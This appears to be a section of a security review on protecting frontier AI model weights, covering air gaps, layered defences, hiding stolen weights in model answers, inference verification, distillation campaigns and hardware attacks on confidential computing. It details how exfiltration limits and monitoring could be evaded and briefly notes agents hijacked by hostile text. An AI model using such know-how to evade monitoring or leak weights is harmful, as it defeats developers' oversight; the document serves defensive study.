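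Because detection is unreliable, much of the effort is going into limiting what a deceived agent can do. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts identified and ranked the areas most in need of work. They put permission frameworks for agents third, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents. Such a framework would set out in detail what an agent may do and let others audit it. The ranking reflects what experts want built and is not evidence of how well these frameworks work. One author co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to consider it.

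Limited permissions seem especially well suited to protecting weights, because agents rarely need to read weights as data. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, AI models run their research experiments in confined environments, separate from the enclaves that hold the weights. An attacker who used hostile text to take complete control of an agent could still make it spoil research or leak what it knew, but would need a second failure elsewhere to reach the weights.

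### What isolation leaves open

Disconnecting a model from the internet does not stop an employee who has a key to the room, but it makes theft harder because the employee has to carry a storage device past the guards. Under RAND's SL5 list, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, and several people must approve each removal. Security plans cannot rely on colleagues to notice a spy in time. A US Defense Department study cited by RAND examined cases in which employees were convicted of taking data out. People had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of these cases, and apparently had not in the rest.

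Isolated and connected data centres need the same cables, cooling and power equipment, which can arrive already compromised. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with this equipment before it is installed, and that components made in China are especially risky, though those made elsewhere may be vulnerable too.

People also carry data into isolated networks, and malware can come with it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Almost half ran automatically when someone plugged the device in, and many went unnoticed for years. Air gaps can also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks had unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year.

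Side-channel attacks, which read signals a computer leaks, need no network connection either. Many experts doubt that anyone could steal a whole model this way, because these channels carry too little data. But an encryption key is far smaller, and a stolen key might be enough to unlock the weights. RAND cites researchers who extracted keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000. AI chips may be more vulnerable than other hardware. According to IAPS, they are probably poorly defended against such attacks, and independent researchers struggle to study them because manufacturers keep the designs secret.

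An intruder who reaches the machines may need very little equipment. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 with a hidden chip that gives remote control of the computer it is plugged into. Other intruders use force. RAND mentions armed robbers who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre in 2007, the fourth break-in there in two years.

These methods usually require someone to recruit a person, interfere with a delivery or enter a building. That takes time, and a failed attempt may end in an arrest. Remote attacks are easier to repeat and to deny. Isolation therefore helps a good deal against states unwilling to take those risks, but less against others. This is consistent with RAND's scores, in which reaching an air-gapped network is one of the routes where OC5 operations improve most on OC4.

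### What layers and repeated attempts do to the odds

Any single defence may fail, so the higher security levels rely on two, four or eight layers at once. Even weak layers can combine into a strong defence if they are independent. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaching each layer, the chance of breaching all of them is 25 per cent with two layers, about 6 per cent with four, and about 0.4 per cent with eight.

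Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a single flaw opens all eight layers together. The attacker's chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004, or about 10 per cent, roughly 26 times as high as before. Adding more layers would hardly help, because the attacker's chance can't fall below 10 per cent while the shared flaw remains that likely. Cutting the chance of a shared flaw to 1 per cent would reduce the attacker's chance to about 1.4 per cent.

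So the low figure depends mainly on the layers being independent, which is hard to achieve. RAND asks that each layer hold even if all the others have failed completely, and that testers attack each one separately. But layers may run on the same chips or share a management network. Experts also told RAND about "break glass" access, which lets certain technical or legal staff reach every relevant encryption key in an emergency. A stolen login with this access could defeat several layers at once.

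If an attacker with a large stock of zero-days could breach each layer 90 per cent of the time, rather than 50 per cent, all eight would fail in about 43 per cent of cases, even if the layers shared no flaw.

Connecting a model to the internet is dangerous partly because an attacker on the other side of the world can keep trying to break in at little risk. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

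The 64 per cent figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If all 20 rely on the same flaw, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the flaw exists, the overall chance of success stays at 5 per cent however often the attacker tries. If the attempts differ from one another, the chance is closer to 64 per cent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better still.

The calculation also assumes that the defender never reacts. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a 20 per cent chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of success over 20 attempts then falls from 64 to about 21 per cent. Good monitoring could therefore reduce the risk more than a modest improvement in the defences themselves, provided that the company can recognise an attempt. That is hard to do against OC5 operations, which may use methods that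 nobody outside has seen.

### Could a narrow interface make up for the connection?

The problems described so far make defence harder, but they don't show that it must fail. The security researcher Mark Dowd, whom RAND quotes, took the pessimistic view that, for a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a particular bug in it is a minor matter. If he is right, a company should worry less about fixing individual flaws than about how much of its system an attacker can reach. But this also suggests a remedy, because the company can reduce that exposure without disconnecting the model.

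Model weights are unusually well suited to protection by restricting connections. They are very large, so capping a connection's speed would slow their theft. Few people need to read them directly, and customers never do. RAND suggests that a customer interface could accept only text and return only the model's output. At SL4, every connection to the protected machines would pass through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary programs. At SL5, the weights of a model in production would sit inside tamper-proof modules that can run and fine-tune the model but have no function for releasing the weights.

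Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites offer an encouraging but partial precedent. They use extremely sensitive digital keys to serve the whole internet, and they keep those keys in hardware built never to release them. But in 2011 attackers broke into two of these organisations, Comodo and DigiNotar, and had false certificates issued, which shows that an intruder can abuse a protected secret without stealing it. An intruder could similarly run an AI model through its own interface. This would be serious, but the developer could stop it, which would not be possible if the intruder had stolen a copy. The hardware that protects keys also would not work for model weights, which are vastly larger and have to be used across many chips at high speed.

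An interface has to be hard to abuse as well as small. RAND points out that an attacker could collect all of a model's weights by repeatedly calling a function that returns just one at a time. Researchers who fine-tune or study a model often want much more flexible access than customers do, and many of their existing tools give them the full weights.

The biggest obstacle seems to be that serving software runs to millions of lines of code and changes every day, so nobody can check it thoroughly. Shi and colleagues recently found a way around part of this problem. They noticed that the large programs that organise inference mostly move data and don't need to read it. They therefore treated those programs as if an attacker already controlled them, and gave sole command of the chips to a separate monitor of 5,600 lines of code. The monitor runs only operations that it has registered in advance,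 and the programs outside it handle customers' data only in encrypted form. In tests, this reduced the system's throughput by at most 5 per cent.

The design aims to keep customers' data separate, not to prevent the theft of weights, and it does not cover attacks through leaked signals. Its basic version also relies on the operating system being secure, and a top state might well compromise it. Still, the design gives reason to think a connected model can be safer than the millions of lines of code around it. A company could let most of that code change freely and focus its checks on a component small enough for a few people to read in full.

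Nobody has yet shown that secure modules can protect the weights of a frontier model at commercial scale. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing version of the modules it proposed, and it left open how they would share weights between chips or how a company would quickly add more when demand rose. Two years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted still ranked designing and building a tamper-proof weight module among the field's top ten priorities.

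## Experiments on taking a model out through a limited connection

The defender's main advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while a typical answer fills a few kilobytes. If the defender limits outgoing data to roughly what customers need, a thief can send the weights out over the same connection only slowly. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would work, and researchers have since made measurements that partly answer the question.

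The basic calculation is:

time = size of the weights ÷ (compression × usable rate)

Compression here means how many times smaller the thief can make the weights, and the usable rate is the part of the permitted outflow that the thief can fill with stolen data. At a usable rate of 1 megabyte per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the weights by a factor of 16, it takes about 1.4 days. A security team has a fair chance of noticing something in 23 days, but a 1.4-day theft can start and finish within a weekend.

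### How far a thief can compress a model

AI companies compress their models to run them more cheaply, but rarely by more than about four times, because the chips have to work with the compressed weights for every token they produce. A thief has to unpack the weights only once. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further this lets a thief compress them. They replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, which saves a lot of space but damages the model. After unpacking the model, they repaired the damage with further training.

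The result was measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The two models tested are small open-weight models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and about 7 billion weights. Each weight normally takes up 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per weight | Approximate compression | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | none | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
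| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, which Brown and colleagues round to 16-fold compression. When a leading method designed for efficient inference compressed the same model to that size, the model did no better than guessing. The repair took a billion tokens of training text, around 0.01 per cent of what Alibaba had used to train the model. A model with random weights learned almost nothing from the same training, so the abilities must have come from the compressed weights.

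The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training, so the table doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more repair training.

The paper's range of 16 to 100 times is therefore better supported at the bottom than at the top. The highest figure, 160 times for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, is based only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on testing the decompressed model. Larger models seemed easier to compress by this measure, which would be bad news for frontier developers if it held up in full tests. But MMLU may not detect damage to the abilities a thief would want most, such as carrying out long programming tasks.

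The time needed also depends on how compressed the model already is. If the 2 terabytes in the example already store each weight in 4 bits, compressing to 1.15 bits makes the model only 3.5 times smaller, and stealing it takes nearly a week instead of 1.4 days.

### What compression does to the odds of theft

To estimate how compression affects the risk of theft, Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who already controls the server and can read the weights, but can't physically remove a storage device. They assume the company inspects all outgoing traffic and limits it to what its customers need. The intruder therefore has to hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers sent to accounts the intruder controls.

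The usable rate is then the data each user receives per day, multiplied by the number of accounts the intruder runs and by the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. At the upper end of their estimates, the intruder runs 200,000 of the 100 million accounts and can use a tenth of each answer. Their example model has 1.8 trillion weights taking up 3.6 terabytes, roughly the size they assume for GPT-4. These figures give the following times.

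| What the service sends | Data per user per day | Theft without compression | Theft with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output a company sells matters even more than compression. Stealing the weights through a service that sends only text is fairly slow, while a service that sends video needs a data limit so high that it hardly protects them. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound. The limit on the language model's servers could then be set for text, even if customers receive video.

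The table may also make text look safer than it is, because the intruder in this calculation receives only 0.2 per cent of the answers. The weights are far larger than a single customer's answers, but all 100 million users together would receive 3 terabytes of text a day, more than enough to carry the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example. A state that could intercept all of this text after it left the building would not need the accounts.

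Slower theft also gives the company more time to catch the intruder. If the chance of detection each day is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the intruder succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 per cent. For the text service, the chance of success is then about 0.2 per cent without compression and 83 per cent with it. But the daily figure is a guess, and at 1 per cent a day the chance with compression would fall to about 15 per cent. The calculation also leaves out that an intruder who uses more accounts may be easier to notice, and that someone may spot the heavy computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines.

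The same researchers tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 per cent. A 10 per cent increase would add about three and a half hours to the 1.4-day theft.
- **Changing the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers.** Pieces stolen at different times should then no longer fit together. The researchers found a cheap way to undo this for one layer, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.
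- **Marking the weights.** A hidden label records where and when a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training.

Brown and colleagues prefer the label because it is cheap and effective, though they did not test it against a thief who tries to remove it. The label helps a company prove that a copy is stolen and trace the leak, but it doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the company can examine the copy. The company might be able to examine a copy that a criminal sells, but a state could keep the weights in its own data centres for years.

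### Checking answers by computing them again

A more promising defence reduces the usable rate. To produce each token, or word fragment, a language model calculates the probability of every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one at random. The software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed, so anyone who repeats the process with the same weights, request and seed should get the same answer.

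*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for stolen data hidden in a model's answers. One machine records every request, answer and random seed. A separate verification server picks some of the records at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model. If an intruder has altered an answer to carry stolen data, some of its tokens won't match the recomputed ones. The check takes less computation than producing the answer did, because the text already exists and the model can process every position in one pass instead of generating one token at a time.

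Honest answers don't always match either. Chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order when busy, which occasionally changes a token. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers split at about 5 per cent of the points where they could have. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, the figure was only about 0.2 per cent.

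An intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide data only in these small differences that arise normally. A position where only one token is plausible can't carry hidden data, while a position with two plausible tokens can carry one bit. A free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry nearly 17 bits. The researchers estimate that about 2 per cent of positions have more than one plausible token. If each of those had two, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, about a thousandth of the capacity of a free choice.

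The measured limit was less strict, because the verifier has to accept some doubtful tokens to avoid constant false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, the largest with 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts with answers of up to 500 tokens. With the largest model, an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly.

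A 200-fold slowdown lengthens the theft of the compressed model from 1.4 days to about 290, and that of the uncompressed model from 23 days to more than 12 years. After 290 days, open-weight models might be nearly as capable as the stolen one. The delay also gives defenders more time to detect the theft. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent a day, the intruder has about a 99 per cent chance of completing a 1.4-day theft, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing a 290-day one.

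The researchers give the example of a 1-terabyte model behind a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Verification raises the time needed to take the model out from about one day to more than 200 days. The example assumes the intruder can use all the outgoing traffic, so the result doesn't depend on how many fake accounts the intruder can run.

False alarms could be a problem in practice. The paper gives their rate as below 1 per cent of tokens in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. A service that produces a billion tokens a day would have up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and about 100,000 at the second. Nobody could review either number by hand, so a company would have to look for accounts or machines that cause unusually many. Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each company. The company doesn't need to recheck every answer, however. If 1 per cent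 of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

The experiments also used the simplest way of generating text. Many commercial services speed this up by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, which would leave an intruder more room to hide data. The method also only detects hidden data, so unless the company holds answers back until they pass the check, data keeps leaving until somebody reacts.

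A company can lower its outflow limit further by compressing the model's legitimate answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had models rewrite their answers briefly and then compressed the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. If the company lowered its limit by the same factor, the 1.4-day theft would take about 48 days even without verification. A smaller model outside the protected system would have to turn the compressed data back into text, but the theft of its weights would be a smaller loss.

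The same study includes an extreme test of how little data can be useful. Anthropic's small Haiku model attempted a problem, asked the larger Opus model ten yes-or-no questions and then tried again. On easier benchmarks, those ten bits of help let Haiku solve 23 to 72 per cent of the problems that it had failed but Opus could solve. On harder benchmarks, the figure was 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the gain apparently came from Haiku thinking again rather than from Opus's answers. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19 per cent of such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 23 per cent with Opus's help. On a set of competition problems, it did better without Opus's help.

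### What legitimate answers give away

A customer can learn something about a model without breaking in. For very simple models, this takes only ordinary algebra. A logistic classifier, which sorts things into two groups, multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Each exact probability gives the customer one equation, so *n* + 1 suitable questions are enough to find the weights and the constant. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who stole such classifiers through an API in 2016. In 2024, other researchers recovered only the final layer of OpenAI's models.

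Recovering a whole language model would mean working backwards through many more layers, each of which transforms the data in ways simple equations don't capture. Companies can also withhold exact probabilities from customers. Extraction has therefore been a much smaller practical threat to frontier models than distillation, which means training another model on their answers.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

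An outflow limit meant to protect the weights doesn't prevent this. If answers average 2 kilobytes, as Rinberg and Karvonen's team assume for messages, 16 million of them total 32 gigabytes, or 1.6 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte model. They would pass through a 1-megabyte-per-second connection in about nine hours. Answers ten times as long would take less than four days. Verification doesn't help either, because every answer is exactly what the model should have produced. A limit low enough to block those answers would also stop the company from serving its other customers.

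Limits on individual accounts work only if the company can tell which accounts belong together. In February's campaigns, each account made fewer than 700 exchanges on average. Uren (2026) describes a later complaint in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 a day per account, which wouldn't look odd for a busy programmer. The campaigns also make the 200,000 accounts that Brown and colleagues imagine seem less far-fetched, since single operations apparently use more than a tenth of that number.

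OpenAI also told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. The White House made similar accusations in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

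China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. A spokesperson said distillation was a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek had previously said it trained its V3 model on data from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft*.

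The accusers have commercial and political interests, and outsiders can't examine most of their evidence. Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile. They say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, among the models it used. Still, Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and several American developers have reported similar activity. Much of China's reply is about whether distillation is legitimate, not whether it took place. Large campaigns probably happened, but it is much less certain how far the resulting models depend on them.

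Developers are trying to make distillation slower and less rewarding. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as accounts that are active around the clock or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. CISA and other agencies suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, or quietly switching them to a weaker model. A company that wrongly suspected a customer would then be selling them a worse product without telling them. Distillers can also avoid using accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some buy records of legitimate users' conversations with the models.

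A distilled copy is worth less to a state than stolen weights. The weights reproduce the original exactly, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and the thief can run them immediately. To distill a model, a state needs a model of its own, the chips to train it and many well-chosen questions. According to Brown and colleagues, distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the ones they learned from. A state also can't distill a model that its developer uses only internally, which may be the model the state wants most.

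But a distiller can copy each new release without breaking in, and the resulting model may be just as dangerous. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic also caught DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, and a model that practises with a good grader can find solutions the grader never gave it. This makes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that China can "never get ahead" by distilling American models less convincing, as reported in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

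An outflow limit can help a developer keep a model's weights safe while customers go on using the model, but it can't keep the model's abilities exclusive, because customers are paying for those abilities.

### If the attacker controls the monitoring

A state that wants the exact weights has to get past the limit, most obviously by attacking the equipment that enforces it. Without a limit, an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could transmit the 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes and the compressed version in less than two.

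Neither the compression study nor the verification study tested such an attack. Brown and colleagues assume that the company's traffic inspection works. Rinberg and colleagues give the intruder full control of the inference server, but assume that the verification server can be trusted, the records are complete, and the intruder can neither choose the seeds nor predict which answers the company will check. They also assume that no data leaves by other routes, such as variations in the timing of answers. An intruder who can falsify the records could avoid the 200-fold slowdown without setting off an alarm, by sending out stolen data while the verifier checks a harmless answer that no customer received.

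An OC5 operation may well be able to break some of these assumptions. Its strengths include planting employees and compromising suppliers, and the experiments did not test how hard it would be to plant someone among the few people responsible for monitoring, or to compromise a supplier of the few machines used for it.

The monitoring equipment should be easier to protect than the service it checks. The verification server doesn't have to be fast or accept connections from customers, so a company could run simple software on it and rarely change that software. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having separate teams run several such servers, with cryptographic records that reveal later changes. Each server would need its own copy of the weights but would have to send out very little. If it made a million checks a day and reported one bit for each, an intruder would need about 2,700 years to get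 even the compressed model out through those reports.

Outflow limits also can't protect encryption keys, because a key is typically only 32 bytes long. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less guarded server and then only needs to steal the key. A company therefore has to put every copy of the weights behind a limit, including the encrypted ones, and guard the keys by other means.

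A hardware device that passes only a fixed amount of data and can't be reprogrammed would be a stronger barrier than a software limit, because an intruder who had taken over every server in the building still couldn't raise the device's limit. A state might instead tamper with the device before delivery, or persuade someone with a key to the room to bypass it with a cable.

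## Tests of hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs

Confidential computing is the main proposal for serving a model online without trusting the machines around it. It is meant to stop an intruder from reading the weights, even on a machine the intruder controls, whereas an outflow limit slows down an intruder who can already read them.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

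Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network cable, because nobody needs to read them there. But a chip can only calculate with unencrypted weights, and Jain and colleagues say that encrypting its memory would slow it far too much.

On an ordinary server, the software that decrypts the weights needs the key, so whoever controls the server can take the key or the decrypted weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists where such an attack could come from: the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several customers), another customer on the same machine, or anyone with physical access.

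### Proof first, then the key

Confidential computing moves the decryption into a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. It also lets the developer check that part before sending it the key. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on the H100, the first AI chip for which NVIDIA offered it. In outline:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can use it.
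2. When the chip starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on its internal software and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record with a key derived from the burned-in one. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, signs a similar report on the software in its own protected memory. Engineers call this signed proof attestation.
4. The developer compares the reports with the software it has approved, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights.
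5. The main processor keeps its protected memory encrypted and sends the weights to the AI chip over an encrypted link. The AI chip decrypts them and blocks the rest of the machine from reading them.

With this hardware, the weights are encrypted everywhere except in the AI chip's own memory, where only access controls protect them. Asad and Grunseid describe that memory as encrypted too, but Gu and colleagues contradict them. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not examine security.

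If all of this works, a developer can run its model in a rented data centre without trusting the operator's staff or software. An intruder who took over the server from the internet would see only encrypted data. That would remove much of the risk along the long path a customer's request takes through the serving system.

The inference software has to run inside the protected area because it uses the weights, and customers' text has to enter too. A flaw like the one Shi and colleagues exploited in vLLM could let an attacker inside, where the encryption no longer helps. Gu and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker who compromises the protected software on the main processor also undermines the AI chip's protection. Confidential computing reduces how much software a developer has to trust, but what remains is large and still handles messages from strangers, so a developer would also want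 a limit on outgoing data.

### How far deployment has got

RAND's experts recommended confidential computing in 2024. RAND thought the technology was not yet ready for production but would be feasible soon, and expected it to improve security a great deal. Even so, RAND put it on the SL4 list, with the note "when available", and asked for more at SL5.

Speed was one obstacle, because a large model needs many chips that constantly exchange data. NVIDIA first released the technology in 2023. For servers with eight H100 or H200 chips, NVIDIA offered a mode that left the links between the AI chips unencrypted to improve performance. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could expose data on those links, but added that suitable equipment for reading them might be hard to get.

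NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt these links. Asad and Grunseid tested eight of them in one server, running each job with the protection on and then off. With it on, a well-configured service ran only about 1 to 3 per cent slower, training ran 10 to 13 per cent slower, and badly configured inference software ran 30 to 40 per cent slower. Both work at Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from reporting small slowdowns, but they changed nothing between runs except the protection.

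The slowdown came almost entirely from communication rather than calculation. Sending one instruction from the main processor to the AI chip took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions, the step took 4 per cent longer. Developers can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by changing their software, without waiting for new chips.

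The results may not carry over to the largest models. The eight chips have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or about 1.5 terabytes in total, so a 2-terabyte model would need more than one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder. NVIDIA's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, should help because, according to VentureBeat, it encrypts every link among 72 AI chips and 36 main processors in a single rack. NVIDIA says the system is moving into full production.

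In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into production. They called the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. The field has no common format for attestation, and companies struggle to manage keys at scale. Security teams also lack monitoring tools that work without breaking the protection, and it is unclear how they should investigate an incident when they can't look inside. This is a problem for defence against states, because hardware that protects the weights may also prevent the company from seeing an intruder.

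Developers can now buy the hardware, and it is fast enough for inference, but they have not yet made it the normal way to serve frontier models.

### What researchers have extracted

Four recent studies show what can go wrong. Two attack the main processors that confidential computing depends on. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) used physical access, while *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that uses only software. *GPUBreach* (2026) and *PAGE404* (2026) concern graphics processors shared by several users. Most AI models run on this type of chip.

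| Research | Product | Access the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Recent Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC server processors | Physical access, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel keys for signing attestation reports, and other keys from protected memory |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | AMD EPYC Milan server processors | Software only | The root secret behind the chip's attestation key |
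| *GPUBreach* | Graphics processors without confidential computing | A program on the same chip | Weights of models with about 7 billion weights |
| *PAGE404* | NVIDIA's GH200, divided among users | A program in another user's share of the chip | Which model was running, and the length of its inputs and outputs |

TEE.fail matters most for frontier models. The server processors encrypt their memory so that the same data in the same place always has the same encrypted form. Chuang and colleagues placed a device between the processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys from the repetitions. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on a forum for Ethereum researchers, puts the time needed for the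 attack at about 15 minutes. Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on an older type of memory.

The researchers extracted the attestation key from a machine that had every update installed and that Intel's checks rated as fully trusted. With that key, they could forge proof of a protected environment that did not exist. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI programs with no protection while passing the checks.

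They did not read any weights from an AI chip in confidential mode. But a thief with forged attestation might not have to, because a developer who believed it would send the weights and their key to a machine the thief could read. The thief might not have to enter the developer's data centre either, because attestation shows that a genuine processor signed a description of the software, but not where that processor is. A spy agency could buy a processor, extract the key in its own laboratory and use it to impersonate a secure server.

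Chuang and colleagues suggest a fairly simple defence against this, which is to accept only listed processors in buildings known to be secure. They report that several blockchain services are introducing such checks. A frontier developer should find this easier than those services do, since it knows which machines it has rented. The attacker would then have to reach one of the listed machines. An attacker who did could still do damage, because the researchers also took keys straight from protected memory without forging anything.

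The makers don't regard this as a flaw they have to fix. Intel's customer notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the product is still not meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

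Both companies assume that the data centre keeps intruders away from the machines. That is reasonable for most customers, but a developer that uses confidential computing to avoid trusting the data centre's operator still has to rely on that operator's physical security.

Guards can't stop every attack of this type. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how researchers took over the security processor inside AMD's Milan chips and read out the burned-in secret, using software alone. Milan dates from 2021, so the result doesn't show that newer processors share the weakness. But because the secret is part of the chip, an update presumably can't replace it once it has leaked.

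GPUBreach shows what confidential computing is supposed to prevent. The researchers read the weights of small open models from a chip's memory while another user was running them. The weights reliably revealed which family a model belonged to, even after further training. PAGE404 revealed far less, and NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. A frontier developer can avoid both problems by not sharing its chips with strangers, which is probably what most already do.

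None of these attacks took the weights of a frontier model from an AI chip in confidential mode. That is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders have had little chance to examine how these chips work. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct NVIDIA's design from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components, and even then couldn't determine which of two internal processors handles attestation. They reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA. A state with people inside a chip company, or with stolen design documents, would start out knowing much more about the design.

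### Where current chips fall short of SL5

Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft SL5 standard covers much more than chips, name three gaps in today's hardware.

The AI chip can't protect itself. On Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the main processor's protected environment, so attacks on Intel and AMD products matter for models that run on NVIDIA's. Thiergart and colleagues would require AI chips to control access to their own memory, so that the rest of the server could not override them even with full administrator rights.

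The exclusion of physical attacks is another gap, for AI chips as well as main processors. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's scheme covers an attacker who taps the link to the chip, replaces its firmware or unplugs it, but not one who opens the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Doing so would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. An OC5 team could practise on chips it had bought, but the real attack would have to be on a running server, because the memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Such an attack seems much less likely than TEE.fail, though outsiders can't say how much less.

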